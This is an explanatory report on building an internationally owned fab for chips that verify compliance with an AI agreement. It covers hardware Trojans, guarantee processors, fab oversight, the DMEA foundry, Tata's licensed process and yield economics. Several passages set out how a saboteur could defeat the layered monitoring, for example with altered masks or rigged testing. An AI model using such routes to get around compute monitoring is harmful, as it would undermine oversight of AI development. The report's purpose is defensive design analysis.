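# Process technology, equipment and staff for an internationally owned verification-chip fab

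## What the fab would make and what it would need

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would probably set rules for what states and companies may do with very large numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. A state that accepts such rules will want evidence that its rivals are following them too. Some proposals would get this evidence from a verification chip, a small security chip that measures, checks or attests what the AI hardware is doing. The states bound by the agreement (the parties) would have to trust this chip, but almost any factory that could make it is on the territory of one party, its allies or its rivals. One possible solution is for an international body (the organization) to own and run a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, on behalf of all the parties.

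Neither the fab nor an agreement that would need it exists. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Days before the summit, the US broadcaster VOA reported that a planned emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet working. Press accounts of the talks mention no proposal from either government for a shared fab.

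### Why rivals distrust each other's chips

It is hard for a buyer to tell whether a finished chip has been tampered with. The sealed package contains millions of transistors (tiny electrical switches), and two chips that behave alike in every ordinary test can still differ in a few of them. Whoever controls the design files or the factory could therefore add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the chip's circuit. A Trojan could make a verification chip certify a forbidden training run as a permitted one. It could also leak the data that passes through the chip, which for an AI company may include the model itself, or let one bloc impair another's data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, raise that last concern about AI chips designed to need periodic licence renewals to keep running.

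Aarne and Petrie give two precedents for this kind of suspicion, the US encryption standards DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. Outsiders could at least study the mathematics of those standards. The science of a chip's physical defences is much younger, and a deliberate flaw in them would be harder to spot. Publishing the whole design would help, as would a review in which the designers justify each choice to sceptical foreigners. If some states still refuse to accept an existing design, the parties could draw up a new one together.

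None of this shows what the factory did afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of building verification into AI chips. It also lists, as work still to do, a method for scanning a chip's layout and checking that it matches the published design code. Until there is a method that works at scale, a party that distrusts the factory has good reason to distrust the chip, however open the design was.

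Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people rather than chips: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide something.

### The guarantee processor

The fullest description of a verification chip is in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's report. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned both. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is the verification chip itself, which collects measurements of what the AI chip is doing and checks them against a rule. The secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and either shows traces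 of any tampering or, in a stronger version, permanently disables the AI chip when someone breaks in.

Suppose the agreement caps the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. The guarantee processor takes measurements, perhaps from the AI chip's memory, the traffic between AI chips or the power they draw. A large run uses thousands of AI chips, so the guarantee processors exchange authenticated messages to add up the total. If the total stays under the cap, they sign a certificate with a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the model, the training data or the code. This is the main attraction for states that would never let a rival's inspectors read them.

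A guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and cryptographic circuits that do not leak their keys through small variations in timing or power use. It has to withstand voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks a signature, so that a false signature passes. It should accept a new rule only when the required parties have approved it. These requirements are demanding, but Petrie and Aarne think several existing designs would meet at least a minimal version of them, including the security processors in ordinary computers known as TPMs.

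Whether a special fab makes sense depends on where the guarantee processor sits. The most secure place is on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip's circuits, because an attacker then has no wires between the two to tamper with. But one factory would have to make both, so the organization would need to manufacture the world's most advanced AI chips. The alternatives put the guarantee processor on its own piece of silicon, in a small chip inside the same package, a plug-in card, or a replacement for the network card that AI chips use to exchange data. Any of these could come from a different, much less advanced factory, so the case for an internationally owned fab depends on them.

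Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. A fab that nobody has begun to plan will miss that date, so it would supply replacements and later generations of chips. In the meantime, the parties would have to use something like the interim standard that Petrie and Aarne describe, which would be built from existing technology and be better than nothing but not fully trusted.

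### How a fab makes a chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 200 or 300 mm across. The fab builds the same circuit many times in a grid on the wafer, then saws the wafer into separate chips, also called dies.

Each layer of the circuit takes roughly the same steps. Deposition first covers the wafer with a thin film, such as metal or an insulator. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive lacquer. In lithography, a machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and a chemical developer washes away some of the resist, leaving the pattern. Etching removes the film where the resist no longer covers it. The layers that form the transistors also need implantation, in which a machine fires impurity atoms into chosen areas of the silicon to change how those areas conduct electricity. The fab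 then strips the resist and begins the next layer.

A fab repeats these steps hundreds of times, first to build the transistors and then to lay down the metal lines that connect them, according to *How are microchips made?*, an introduction from the Belgian chip research institute imec. *How microchips are made*, from the Dutch lithography-machine maker ASML, says a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, all of which must line up to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Older processes need far fewer layers. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, counts packaging as the last main step, when the die gets its casing and electrical contacts. Many companies package chips in another building or another country, which makes it harder to keep the chip under continuous watch.

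The repetition makes the business hard. If each step in a 400-step process ruined just one chip in a thousand, only about 67% of the chips would survive. Engineers call the share of working chips on a wafer the yield, and they spend months or years raising it by adjusting temperatures, gas flows, exposure times and other settings, one step at a time.

### Whether an old node would do

Each generation of chip manufacturing process is called a node and has a name such as 130 nm or 28 nm. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip and is now closer to a label, but a smaller number still means denser circuits. The 130 nm node entered mass production around 2001 and 28 nm around 2011. Today's leading AI chips are made on nodes several generations newer than 28 nm.

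Petrie and Aarne describe the guarantee processor as smaller, simpler and "less performance sensitive" than the AI chip it monitors, all of which favours an old node. An old node also makes the chip easier to verify, because a suspicious party can more easily photograph larger features and compare them with the design. An old process also has fewer steps to get right.

But the same paper also makes a suggestion that favours a newer process, which is that the guarantee processor double-check some of the AI chip's work by redoing it. It suggests giving the processor about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell, an Nvidia AI chip with 192 similar computing blocks. According to Nvidia, a Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so 1/192 of it is about 1.1 billion. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2002, a 130 nm chip and the main processor of many desktop computers, had 55 million. A guarantee processor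 at 130 nm would therefore need the circuitry of some twenty Pentium 4s, and would still run more slowly than the part it was checking. At 28 nm the same 1.1 billion transistors might fit in 80 to 100 mm², an unremarkable size for a chip. Transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, but the gap between the two nodes is so wide that this matters little.

The version that replaces the network card raises a separate difficulty, because current cards handle up to 800 gigabits of data a second and can encrypt it as it passes. The oldest usable node therefore depends on what the parties want the chip to do. A chip that reads a power meter, keeps time and signs certificates could probably be made at 130 nm. If it has to recompute the AI chip's work or sit in the path of its data, 28 nm looks like the oldest node worth considering.

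### Watching the fab

Aarne and Petrie propose that production be overseen by an international body with staff or monitors from the member states, by each main state separately, or by both. They do not call for an internationally owned fab, but such a fab would have to accept the measures they list.

The first measure would lock the fab's equipment to the one approved design, so that each machine would need authorization from the international body's representative before it made anything else. The proposal does not specify how to engineer such a lock, which is not trivial. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on its mask, and an implanter follows whatever settings someone has loaded, so a useful lock has to cover the masks and settings as well as the machines.

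After manufacture, every chip would go through automated testing by someone other than the manufacturer, ideally the international body, several member states, or both. Chips from each production line would be assigned to testing sites at random, so that a saboteur in the fab could not count on a sympathetic tester. The testers would also examine a small random sample of finished chips much more closely, including with detailed imaging. If the organization owned the fab and also ran the tests, it would be checking its own work, so the testing would have to go to the parties' own laboratories or to a part of the organization that the fab's managers do not control.

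Cameras would run continuously on site, and one representative of each major bloc of member states would always be present. Access would be strictly limited, and staff would be checked for ties to intelligence agencies. Chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. Customers would receive a random assortment, so nobody could arrange to buy a doctored batch, and outside security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the oversight procedures, paying people who find flaws in them, and inviting teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the production line. They think secrecy would help little, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

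They defend the arrangement by arguing that an attacker would have to defeat many layers in a row. He would need to subvert several machines while observers watched, put the Trojan into particular batches, rig the random assignment so that those batches reached a corrupt testing site, and then hope that the final sampling missed them. They judge this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. The judgement seems sound if the layers are independent, but nobody has yet run such a scheme, and layers inside one building may be less independent than they appear. A modern fab moves its wafers by robot and generally keeps its machine settings on central computers, so an observer in the cleanroom sees only closed machines. To check that a machine worked as it should, he has to read its settings and logs, which contain exactly what the owner of the manufacturing process will want to keep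 secret.

### Recipe, machines and people

An organization running this fab would need a process recipe, the full ordered list of manufacturing steps with the machine settings, materials and measurements for each. A good yield depends on hundreds of exact settings, whereas textbooks give only the general sequence of deposition, lithography and etching. The recipe comes with a process design kit, a set of files that chip designers use to find out what the process can make. The organization could develop its own recipe, which would take years and many spoiled wafers, or license one from a company that already has one. A licence normally includes a technology transfer, in which the seller's engineers help the new fab run test wafers until its results match those of the original fab.

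The fab would need equipment for every kind of processing step and instruments to inspect the wafers between steps. For some types of machine, there are only a few suppliers in the world. The machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's technicians for as long as they run. Governments can block any of these through export controls, so the fab would depend on continuing permission from the suppliers' home states, some of which may not be parties to the agreement.

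Third, the fab needs process engineers who can work out why yield has fallen, technicians who can keep the machines running, and enough of both to cover every shift. Much of what these people know isn't written down. The staff also have the best opportunity to plant a Trojan, so each party, unlike an ordinary chip company's customers, will care who they are and where they come from.

The organization could not obtain process technology, equipment and staff separately, because each depends on the others. A process recipe is tuned to particular models of machine, so using another supplier's machine can mean redoing months of adjustment. The engineers who know a recipe best work for the company that owns it. Export law in the United States, for example, treats technical knowledge much as it treats equipment, so showing a controlled process to a foreign colleague can require a licence, just as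 shipping a machine can.

### How many wafers

All this trouble would be easier to justify if the parties needed a great many chips. An illustrative calculation suggests that they would not. Suppose they want 5 million verification chips, one for each of 5 million AI chips, and that each verification chip measures 25 mm² and comes from an old process on 200 mm wafers. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

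gross dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second takes off the incomplete dies around the edge. With d = 200 mm and S = 25 mm² the formula gives 1,257 − 89, or about 1,168 dies. At a yield of 80% about 934 of them work, and 5 million working chips take about 5,400 wafers.

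Commercial 200 mm fabs commonly process tens of thousands of wafers a month. A reasonable figure for a mid-sized fab is 30,000, and the entire order would use less than six days of that capacity. Spread over a year, the order would be 450 wafers a month, or 1.5% of the fab's capacity. That is 18 lots a month, where a lot is a batch of 25 wafers that travels through the fab together.

The order would still be small under harsher assumptions. If the yield were only 50%, it would grow to about 8,600 wafers. If the parties chose the more capable chip, at 28 nm and 100 mm², production would move to 300 mm wafers, the size fabs use for that node. The formula then gives about 640 dies per wafer, so at 80% yield the order would be about 9,800 wafers, well under a month's output for a large commercial fab.

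A fab cannot shrink in proportion to its orders, because it needs at least one of every type of machine however few wafers it processes. The parties would pay for equipment that mostly stood idle, and the engineers would have few wafers to learn from as they tried to raise the yield. The organization could sell the spare capacity to ordinary customers and make chips to their designs, as a foundry does. But then the machines could no longer be locked to one approved design, and the observers would also have to keep track of those customers' chips.

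## A US government fab that runs on licensed processes

Weapons stay in service for decades, but a chip inside one can disappear from the market within two years of the military buying it. The US Defense Department buys too few chips to persuade a manufacturer to keep an old production line open. In 1997 it set up the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency near Sacramento, California, to keep such chips available and protect the supply from tampering. DMEA has its own small fab, the Advanced Reconfigurable Manufacturing for Semiconductors (ARMS) foundry, which began operating in November 2003.

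This fab is the closest existing case to the one the organization would need. A public body owns it, its chips have to be trustworthy, it makes them in tiny quantities, and its process recipes come from private companies.

Even the US government needed outside help to get the foundry running. The contractor JMAR helped design and build it in 1998, five years before it opened, and then played a large part in installing its processes, according to the trade-press report *Jmar to Upgrade Chips at ARMS Foundry* (2006). In 2006 JMAR still had a group of process engineers next door and was working on a $4.2 million subcontract to improve the processes. The foundry had more than a hundred engineers and support specialists at the time.

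### The licence bargain

DMEA licenses its processes from US chip companies. The Defense Logistics Agency's budget document *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support (DMEA)* (2014) describes the terms. The government holds the licence, and the company transfers its process to DMEA, which installs it in its own fab and can keep it there for as long as the military needs it. In return, industry gets the right to bid first on any resulting production.

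The Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020) includes a chart of how DMEA handles an order. When a military customer needs a part that nobody will sell, DMEA looks for leftover stock or a substitute. If it finds neither, it works out a technical solution and asks commercial suppliers to make it. If they can't, DMEA designs the part for one of its licensed processes, but it has to offer the order to the company that licensed the process to it. If the company accepts, DMEA sends it the design and the company makes the chips. DMEA starts its own production only if the company turns the order down.

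A company gives up very little under these terms. It often no longer uses the process commercially, and DMEA's fab receives only orders that the company has just declined. The budget document also stresses that DMEA is government-owned and government-operated, so a licensor's secrets don't end up with a competitor. A private foundry with the same licence could use it to take the licensor's customers.

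The organization could make a similar offer, since it would also be a public body that does not aim to sell chips for profit. Using an old node would help, because a company has less to lose from sharing a process that earns it little. The organization would also need only one process, whereas DMEA has to keep several for its many kinds of chip.

But the right of first refusal would defeat the purpose of the organization's fab, because a licensor that took the order would make the verification chips in its own factory. DMEA can accept this because it is content for a US company to make the part. Its licensors also seem to have little interest in such small orders. Of the 882 solutions that the auditors classified as not needing the foundry, only one was a chip that DMEA had designed and passed to industry to make. A licensor might be more likely to take an order for five million chips.

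A narrower licence would suit the organization better. The organization could promise to make only verification chips for the parties, and in exchange the licensor would give up its right to bid. The organization could not then sell spare capacity to ordinary customers, because it would be competing with the company that supplied its process. It would have to leave that capacity idle.

### Masks from a commercial supplier

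The DoD Inspector General notes that DMEA buys its masks from a commercial company and uses them to print wafers in its own fab. An altered mask would put the same alteration into every chip printed from it. Observers inside the fab would see the machines running normally, and a lock that accepted only approved masks wouldn't help if an approved mask had been altered.

DMEA protects itself by auditing and certifying its whole supply chain, including the firms that prepare the mask data and those that make the masks, according to I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted*. A certified company must be able to show a proper chain of custody and prevent tampering. The military customers accept DMEA's certification because they and DMEA answer to the same government. The organization could also certify a mask maker, but the firm would be in some state's territory, and that state's rivals would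 have to trust the firm.

The organization could avoid this by making its own masks. That would require a machine to draw the patterns, instruments to inspect them, and another set of specialists, all for a few dozen masks. It would also add to the equipment that a supplier's government could refuse to export.

It would probably be better to buy the masks and let every party inspect them before use. Masks are much easier to inspect than finished chips, because in most lithography machines the pattern on the mask is four or five times larger than the pattern it prints, and one set could serve for a very long production run. After the masks passed inspection, the fab could keep them under the parties' seals, although it would have to take them out for cleaning and check them again afterwards.

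Masks are hard to check against the chip design because fabs deliberately distort the shapes on them, so that the blurring of light in the lithography machine brings the shapes back to roughly the intended form. To tell a legitimate distortion from a malicious one, an inspector needs to know the rules for making them, which belong to the licensor. The licensor may be happy to give these rules to the US government but not to show them to several foreign ones. The process licence would therefore have to specify what the inspectors may see, because this would be hard to negotiate once the fab had started work.

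### What the auditors counted

The audit followed a complaint to a Defense Department hotline. It alleged that DMEA had received requests for tens of thousands of obsolete chips and had fielded only five from its foundry. Between July 2019 and February 2020, the auditors examined the 1,592 requests that DMEA had received from January 2014 to June 2019. They concentrated on the 908 that came from the military services and other parts of the department.

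DMEA officials compiled the list by hand from several databases, so the auditors checked it by comparing 29 of the solutions with documents or with what the customers told them. They also surveyed Army and Air Force purchasing staff to look for missing requests, but left out the Navy because it didn't provide a contact in time. The sample of solutions wasn't random, so it is weak evidence of the error rate across the whole list, but it did include all five jobs that DMEA had done in the foundry.

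DMEA had solved 882 of the 908 requests without using the foundry. It could not solve ten, and customers dropped another eleven. It made one wafer lot for each of the remaining five. Contractors handled 531 of the 882 under a large engineering contract. Another 233 customers got access to GlobalFoundries, a commercial foundry with fabs in the United States, through a contract that DMEA manages.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the foundry, because those 233 customers had asked for GlobalFoundries. If we count only the 643 requests for help with a microelectronics problem, the foundry still handled fewer than 1% of them. That share is low partly because DMEA's policy is to leave work to commercial companies whenever they can do it, so it doesn't show that the foundry worked badly.

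Two of the five lots yielded 400 replacement chips for a secure military communications system used in aircraft including the F-15. DMEA delivered them in March 2016. An employee at the air base that ordered them told the auditors that an outside manufacturer would have been hard to find, partly because the government's rights to some of the drawings covered only its own use. The organization could benefit from a public fab in the same way if a company agreed to share technical data with it but not with another manufacturer.

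The other three lots produced 130 bare dies for research. The Air Force Research Laboratory used 40 of them to check its chip inspection methods. The organization could similarly make some deliberately altered chips to test whether the parties' inspectors notice the changes. This would be one of the few good uses for the fab's idle time, though the fab would have to account for every altered chip so that none reached a data centre.

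Eight of the ten failures happened because customers couldn't supply enough technical data. In the other two, DMEA lacked the engineers or the processes. It turned down one request for a radio component because all its engineers were busy on other projects. DMEA was short of engineers in the same years that its fab made five lots.

### The price of staying ready

DMEA spent $32.4 million maintaining the foundry over those five and a half years, or about $6.5 million per lot and $61,000 for each of the 530 chips and dies it delivered. The money went on labour, subcontractors, maintenance, chemicals, gases and wafers. The auditors' list of costs doesn't include process licences or the original building and machines, so the full cost was probably higher.

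These averages are a poor guide to what another lot would have cost. Most of the bill, about $5.9 million a year, was presumably for keeping the machines and staff ready, and DMEA would have paid it whether the foundry made five lots or fifty. The auditors found that nobody had studied whether this readiness was worth the money, even though DMEA had budgeted another $35.8 million for the following five years. They recommended that the department assess whether it still needed the foundry.

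The department's acting director for research and technology agreed to carry out the assessment but disputed some of the reasoning. She wrote that suitable US sources of military chips were few and increasingly at risk, so it was wrong to suggest that customers could simply go elsewhere. She added that many customers relied on DMEA's expertise to work out what they needed. The auditors replied that the customers themselves had said they would look for another foundry. The Air Force laboratory had named Sandia National Laboratories and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as candidates.

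Her point about scarce suppliers is reasonable. A spare fab may be worth having as insurance, even if it almost never runs, provided the alternatives really could disappear. Her point about expertise is weaker because DMEA gave nearly all of its help without using the foundry, though running a fab may well make its engineers better advisers.

The department had recently faced the same question about a planned replacement. DMEA began the project in 2010 to get more advanced technology, and the Defense Logistics Agency's budget for 2012 includes $30 million for a 90 nm "Next Generation Foundry" that appears to be the same project. Construction began in 2017. By March 2019 a design change had added three years to the schedule, and the estimated cost had risen from $174 million to $367 million. Independent reviewers found that other sources could provide the same capabilities for less, and department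 officials concluded that the fab's capabilities would far exceed any likely need. They stopped construction in May 2019.

The organization would spread its costs over far more chips than DMEA does. The illustrative order of five million chips used earlier would take about 216 lots, against DMEA's five. Suppose that the organization's fab cost ten times as much to maintain as DMEA's, or $59 million a year. If it filled the order in one year and then stood ready for another five years, the upkeep would come to about $71 a chip. If its building and machines cost $367 million, the estimate for DMEA's replacement fab, they would add $73 a chip. Both per-chip figures are very rough, and a fab under international guard might cost much more. But leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so an idle fab looks affordable for the parties if each verification chip protects one of them.

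### After the audit

It is unclear whether the department ever finished the assessment, but the foundry seems to have stayed open after the audit. In a contract notice that was online by early 2025, *Manufacturing Sustainment & Engineering Support*, DMEA sought a company to maintain the ARMS foundry and its laboratories and provide engineering support for them.

DMEA's more recent descriptions of itself give the foundry less prominence. The 2014 budget document called it "unique" and explained the process licences at length. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025), which requests $135 million for the whole of DMEA, still mentions fabrication and "small runs" of critical chips, and still assures companies that government ownership protects their secrets. But it doesn't name the in-house foundry, and it says much more about access to commercial manufacturers.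 DMEA's web page *Organic Engineering*, online in March 2026, lists the manufacture of high-voltage and radio-frequency components for sensitive military uses among its in-house work, but doesn't name the foundry either. These sources don't prove that the foundry has closed, and they don't show how often it runs.

The larger contracts go to industry. In 2023 DMEA signed a ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion (Munoz, 2023). In 2026 it began looking for US foundries to join another programme worth up to $500 million, according to GovConWire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*. The notice reposted by G2Xchange shows that this programme covers masks as well as wafers. DMEA still decides which manufacturers the military can trust, and buys most of the manufacturing from them.

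The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) argues that only a company with large commercial sales can pay for a fab at the most advanced nodes, so the department should share commercial fabs and accept weaker security controls. This argument is much weaker for a verification chip at 130 nm or 28 nm, because the organization wouldn't need to rebuild its fab every few years to keep up.

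The committee also discusses plants that the government owns and a contractor operates, such as some US Army ammunition factories. The contractor can sell to other customers, but the Army's orders come first in an emergency. The committee thinks majority government ownership would be excessive for a large commercial chip foundry, because the military would use so little of its output. The organization would benefit from having a contractor operate its fab because the company could bring its own process and experienced engineers. But one country's company would then be in charge of the machines, and the parties would have to watch it as closely as they would an ordinary foundry.

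### Several governments instead of one

DMEA has to convince only the US government that its chips are sound. If the Defense Department trusts the foundry's managers, it doesn't matter much whether China or Russia does. Public ownership alone wouldn't satisfy the international organization's parties, because each would worry about what the others' representatives were doing inside the fab.

Staffing is simpler for DMEA as well. It works on classified equipment for US intelligence operations and can use ordinary US security clearances to decide whom to admit. The United States, China and other potential parties to an international fab have no clearance they would all accept. If each party could reject anyone it distrusted, the organization running the fab might struggle to find enough people who knew the process.

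The organization's licensors would also have more to fear than DMEA's do. A US company that licenses a process to DMEA deals with its own government under US law, and the process never has to leave the United States. The organization might have to obtain an export licence before the process could leave the country. Even if the organization sold nothing, some of its member states would have chip companies of their own. China's government, for example, holds large stakes in Chinese chipmakers. A licensor would reasonably worry that a Chinese engineer might work at the fab for a few years and then take its secrets home.

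A leak would do limited damage because the process is old. Companies in several countries, including China, already make chips at 130 nm and 28 nm, so a leaked recipe would give them useful details rather than a new capability. A licensor might accept that risk for a reasonable fee, especially if its own government wanted the agreement to succeed. It would be much more reluctant to share a process that still gave it a lead.

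The licence would also have to last. DMEA can promise its customers to keep a process in place for as long as they need it, because no foreign government can order the licensor to withdraw its help. The organization would need terms that survived the sale or bankruptcy of the licensor and, ideally, the departure of the licensor's home state from the agreement. It could keep a complete copy of the recipe on site, but a contract can't guarantee that the home state will keep letting the licensor's engineers visit.

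DMEA's replacement fab was stopped by the argument that commercial sources were cheaper, which wouldn't apply directly here. The Defense Department was willing to use those sources, whereas parties that trusted a commercial foundry wouldn't need the organization's fab at all. But the members' finance ministries would still be paying for a factory that stood idle for most of the year, and each could threaten to withhold its share of the upkeep. The organization should secure several years of funding before it signs a process licence.

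## An Indian fab built on a Taiwanese process

Tata Electronics, part of the Indian conglomerate Tata, is building India's first large commercial fab at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese foundry. Tata Electronics had never run a fab, and it wanted processes that still make money for their owner, whereas DMEA's licensors often have no further commercial use for the processes they share. The organization would probably start from a similar position to Tata Electronics, with money and political backing but no manufacturing process and no engineers who had worked with one.

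Two earlier Indian bids did not produce a fab. The government pays much of the cost of a new fab, but the India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that runs the scheme, requires applicants to "own or possess production grade licensed technologies". In 2023 the government seemed about to refuse a joint venture between the mining group Vedanta and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, probably because of its strict criteria, which include such a licence, according to India Briefing. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, offered to transfer its 65 nm process to another group and use half of that group's fab capacity, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

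### What Tata bought

Tata and PSMC finalized their agreement in September 2024. PSMC helps design and build the fab, licenses several processes to Tata, and provides engineering support until the processes work at Dholera, according to Tata Electronics (2024). Tata Group's *Building India's Semiconductor Backbone* (2026) calls this a "Build, License, Transfer" agreement and adds that PSMC is helping train a core team of Tata engineers at its own fab. PSMC has a department that sells its know-how to other countries for royalties and invests no money in their fabs, according to TrendForce (2024).

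This arrangement would suit the organization because no company would own part of its fab. But a licensor that hasn't invested in the fab would lose little if it failed. Tower would have had a stronger reason to make its process work, because it planned to use half the capacity itself.

The fab's processes range from 110 nm to 28 nm on 300 mm wafers, with a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, according to the India Semiconductor Mission's *scheme statistics*. At that rate, and with the 80% yield assumed earlier, it could make five million 25 mm² verification chips in less than two days.

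The same table lists the investment as ₹91,526 crore, or about $11 billion (a crore is ten million). About half of that will go on equipment, and the fab will cost about $500 million a year to run, according to Financial Express' *Equipment to make up about half of Tata Electronics' $11-bn chip fab*. These figures are a poor guide to what the organization would pay, because India's subsidy scheme accepts only fabs that can process at least 40,000 wafers a month.

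Published figures for the subsidy vary because they are shares of different totals. The central government pays half of the "eligible" cost. Its March 2025 agreement with Tata provides ₹33,978 crore, according to SCC Online's *semiconductor fabrication agreement Gujarat*, which is 37% of the full investment. Gujarat adds 40% of the amount the central government approves, according to GSEM's *Gujarat Semiconductor Policy*, which would be another ₹13,591 crore. Together, the two would cover 70% of the eligible cost but 52% of the full investment. The first figure is probably why PSMC's chairman said that the government would provide 70% of the money.

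The licence seems to be a small part of the project's cost. Nystedt (2025) relayed an unconfirmed media report that Tata would pay PSMC up to $320 million in licence fees, about 3% of the total. Taiwan News reported firmer terms for VSMC, a joint venture in Singapore, which agreed to pay the Taiwanese foundry TSMC $150 million, plus royalties on revenue, for seven processes between 130 nm and 40 nm. TSMC was a large shareholder in one of VSMC's parents, so an unrelated company might have paid more. If the organization paid $150 million and ordered five million chips, the licence would add $30 to the cost of each chip. The organization would have no sales revenue to pay royalties on, so it would need to agree a fixed fee or a fee per wafer.

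### Eighteen months late, starting at 90 nm

When India's cabinet approved the project in early 2024, the Prime Minister's Office mentioned 28 nm and promised that construction would start within 100 days. Tata originally aimed to begin commercial production by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a new date of mid-2028. In November a Tata executive said the fab was still under construction and equipment would start to arrive in 2027. ANI's *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development* (2026) reported that construction was at an advanced stage in December. Tata's chief executive says the project is on track to meet its commitments to the government, which may allow more time than Tata's public target did.

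Sachdev and Phartiyal, in *Tata Electronics to launch India's first chip fab using older technology*, reported that the fab would begin mostly at 90 nm. Tata replied that it had always planned to start with 55 nm and 90 nm, although its group chairman had written in an annual report that "we have chosen to start our chip journey at the 28nm node". PSMC said that fabs commonly introduce older nodes first. That is sensible engineering, but it means a 28 nm licence doesn't guarantee 28 nm chips when the fab opens. A verification chip that rechecks the AI chip's work probably needs 28 nm, so parties that want one should ask the licensor when that node will be available.

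PSMC was already reporting gains from the deal in the second quarter of 2025, according to Chen and Wang's *PSMC reports bigger 2Q25 loss*. Vaishnaw expects Dholera's first wafer in 2028, at least two and a half years later, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). The organization would do better to hold back much of the fee until the process works in its own fab.

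### Moving the recipe

Tata's announcement of the agreement doesn't describe the stages of the transfer, but most transfers follow a similar order. The length of each stage varies a great deal between fabs.

The licensor begins by freezing one version of its process, because a new fab can't match a recipe that keeps changing. Working fabs keep changing their recipes, for example to raise the yield or replace a chemical that a supplier has discontinued. The frozen version comes with the results of each step at the donor fab (the licensor's fab that already runs the process). Compiling the recipe and results might take weeks if the donor keeps good records, and months if its engineers have made adjustments without writing them down. The frozen version would also give the parties a fixed recipe to approve.

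The new fab then buys the same models of machine as the donor where it can. Intel took this furthest with its "Copy Exactly!" policy, under which its fabs copied even details that had no obvious effect on the chips. Matching the machines is harder for an old process because the manufacturer may no longer sell the model, in which case the buyer has to find a used one or adapt the recipe to a newer machine. Even machines of the same model differ slightly, so engineers run plain wafers through each one and adjust it until the film thickness or etch depth matches the donor's. Each machine can take weeks to install and adjust, and a large fab can take a year or more to equip. For Dholera, Tata has agreements with ASML for lithography machines and with Tokyo Electron for other equipment.

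Engineers next run wafers through only a few steps at a time, called partial-flow wafers, because a fault in a complete wafer could lie in any of several hundred steps. A partial-flow wafer might receive one layer of metal lines, whose width and electrical resistance the engineers can measure within days. The donor can also send half-finished wafers for the new fab to complete. If those work but wafers made entirely at the new fab don't, the fault is probably in the first half of the process. This work usually takes several months, though much of it can happen while other machines are still arriving.

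When the separate parts work, the fab runs the whole process on test chips that the donor has made many times. These contain rows of transistors, long metal lines and blocks of memory. Memory is particularly useful because engineers can tell from the address of a failed bit where on the chip to look. A fab commonly needs one to two days for each mask layer, so a 90 nm process with about 30 masks takes around six weeks. Four rounds, each started after the results of the last are in, would take almost six months.

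The fab must also show that its chips will last. A standard test runs 77 chips from each of three wafer lots at 125°C for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none may fail. If 1% of all chips were going to fail, a sample of 231 would pass only about 10% of the time, because 0.99²³¹ ≈ 0.10. The heat makes the chips age faster, by a factor that engineers usually estimate as

acceleration = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

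where T₁ is the temperature in normal use, T₂ the test temperature (both in kelvins), k Boltzmann's constant, and E an energy that depends on the cause of failure, often taken as 0.7 electronvolts. For a chip that normally runs at 55°C the factor is about 78, so the test represents almost nine years of use. At 85°C it is only about 10, and the same test represents little more than one year. A verification chip may sit right beside a hot AI chip, so the parties should probably insist on a longer test. Separate tests of the metal lines and the transistors' insulation bring the whole stage to several months.

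The new fab will usually still have a lower yield than the donor. A simple model of yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose the donor has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and the new fab has 1. For a 25 mm² chip, the donor's yield is 95% and the new fab's is 78%. For a 100 mm² chip the yields are 82% and 37%.

A commercial fab may spend more than a year closing this gap, because its profits depend on it. The organization could stop sooner, since it needs so few wafers that it can waste some. But it would have to account for every failed chip, and a process that ruins many chips tends to leave weak spots in some of those that pass.

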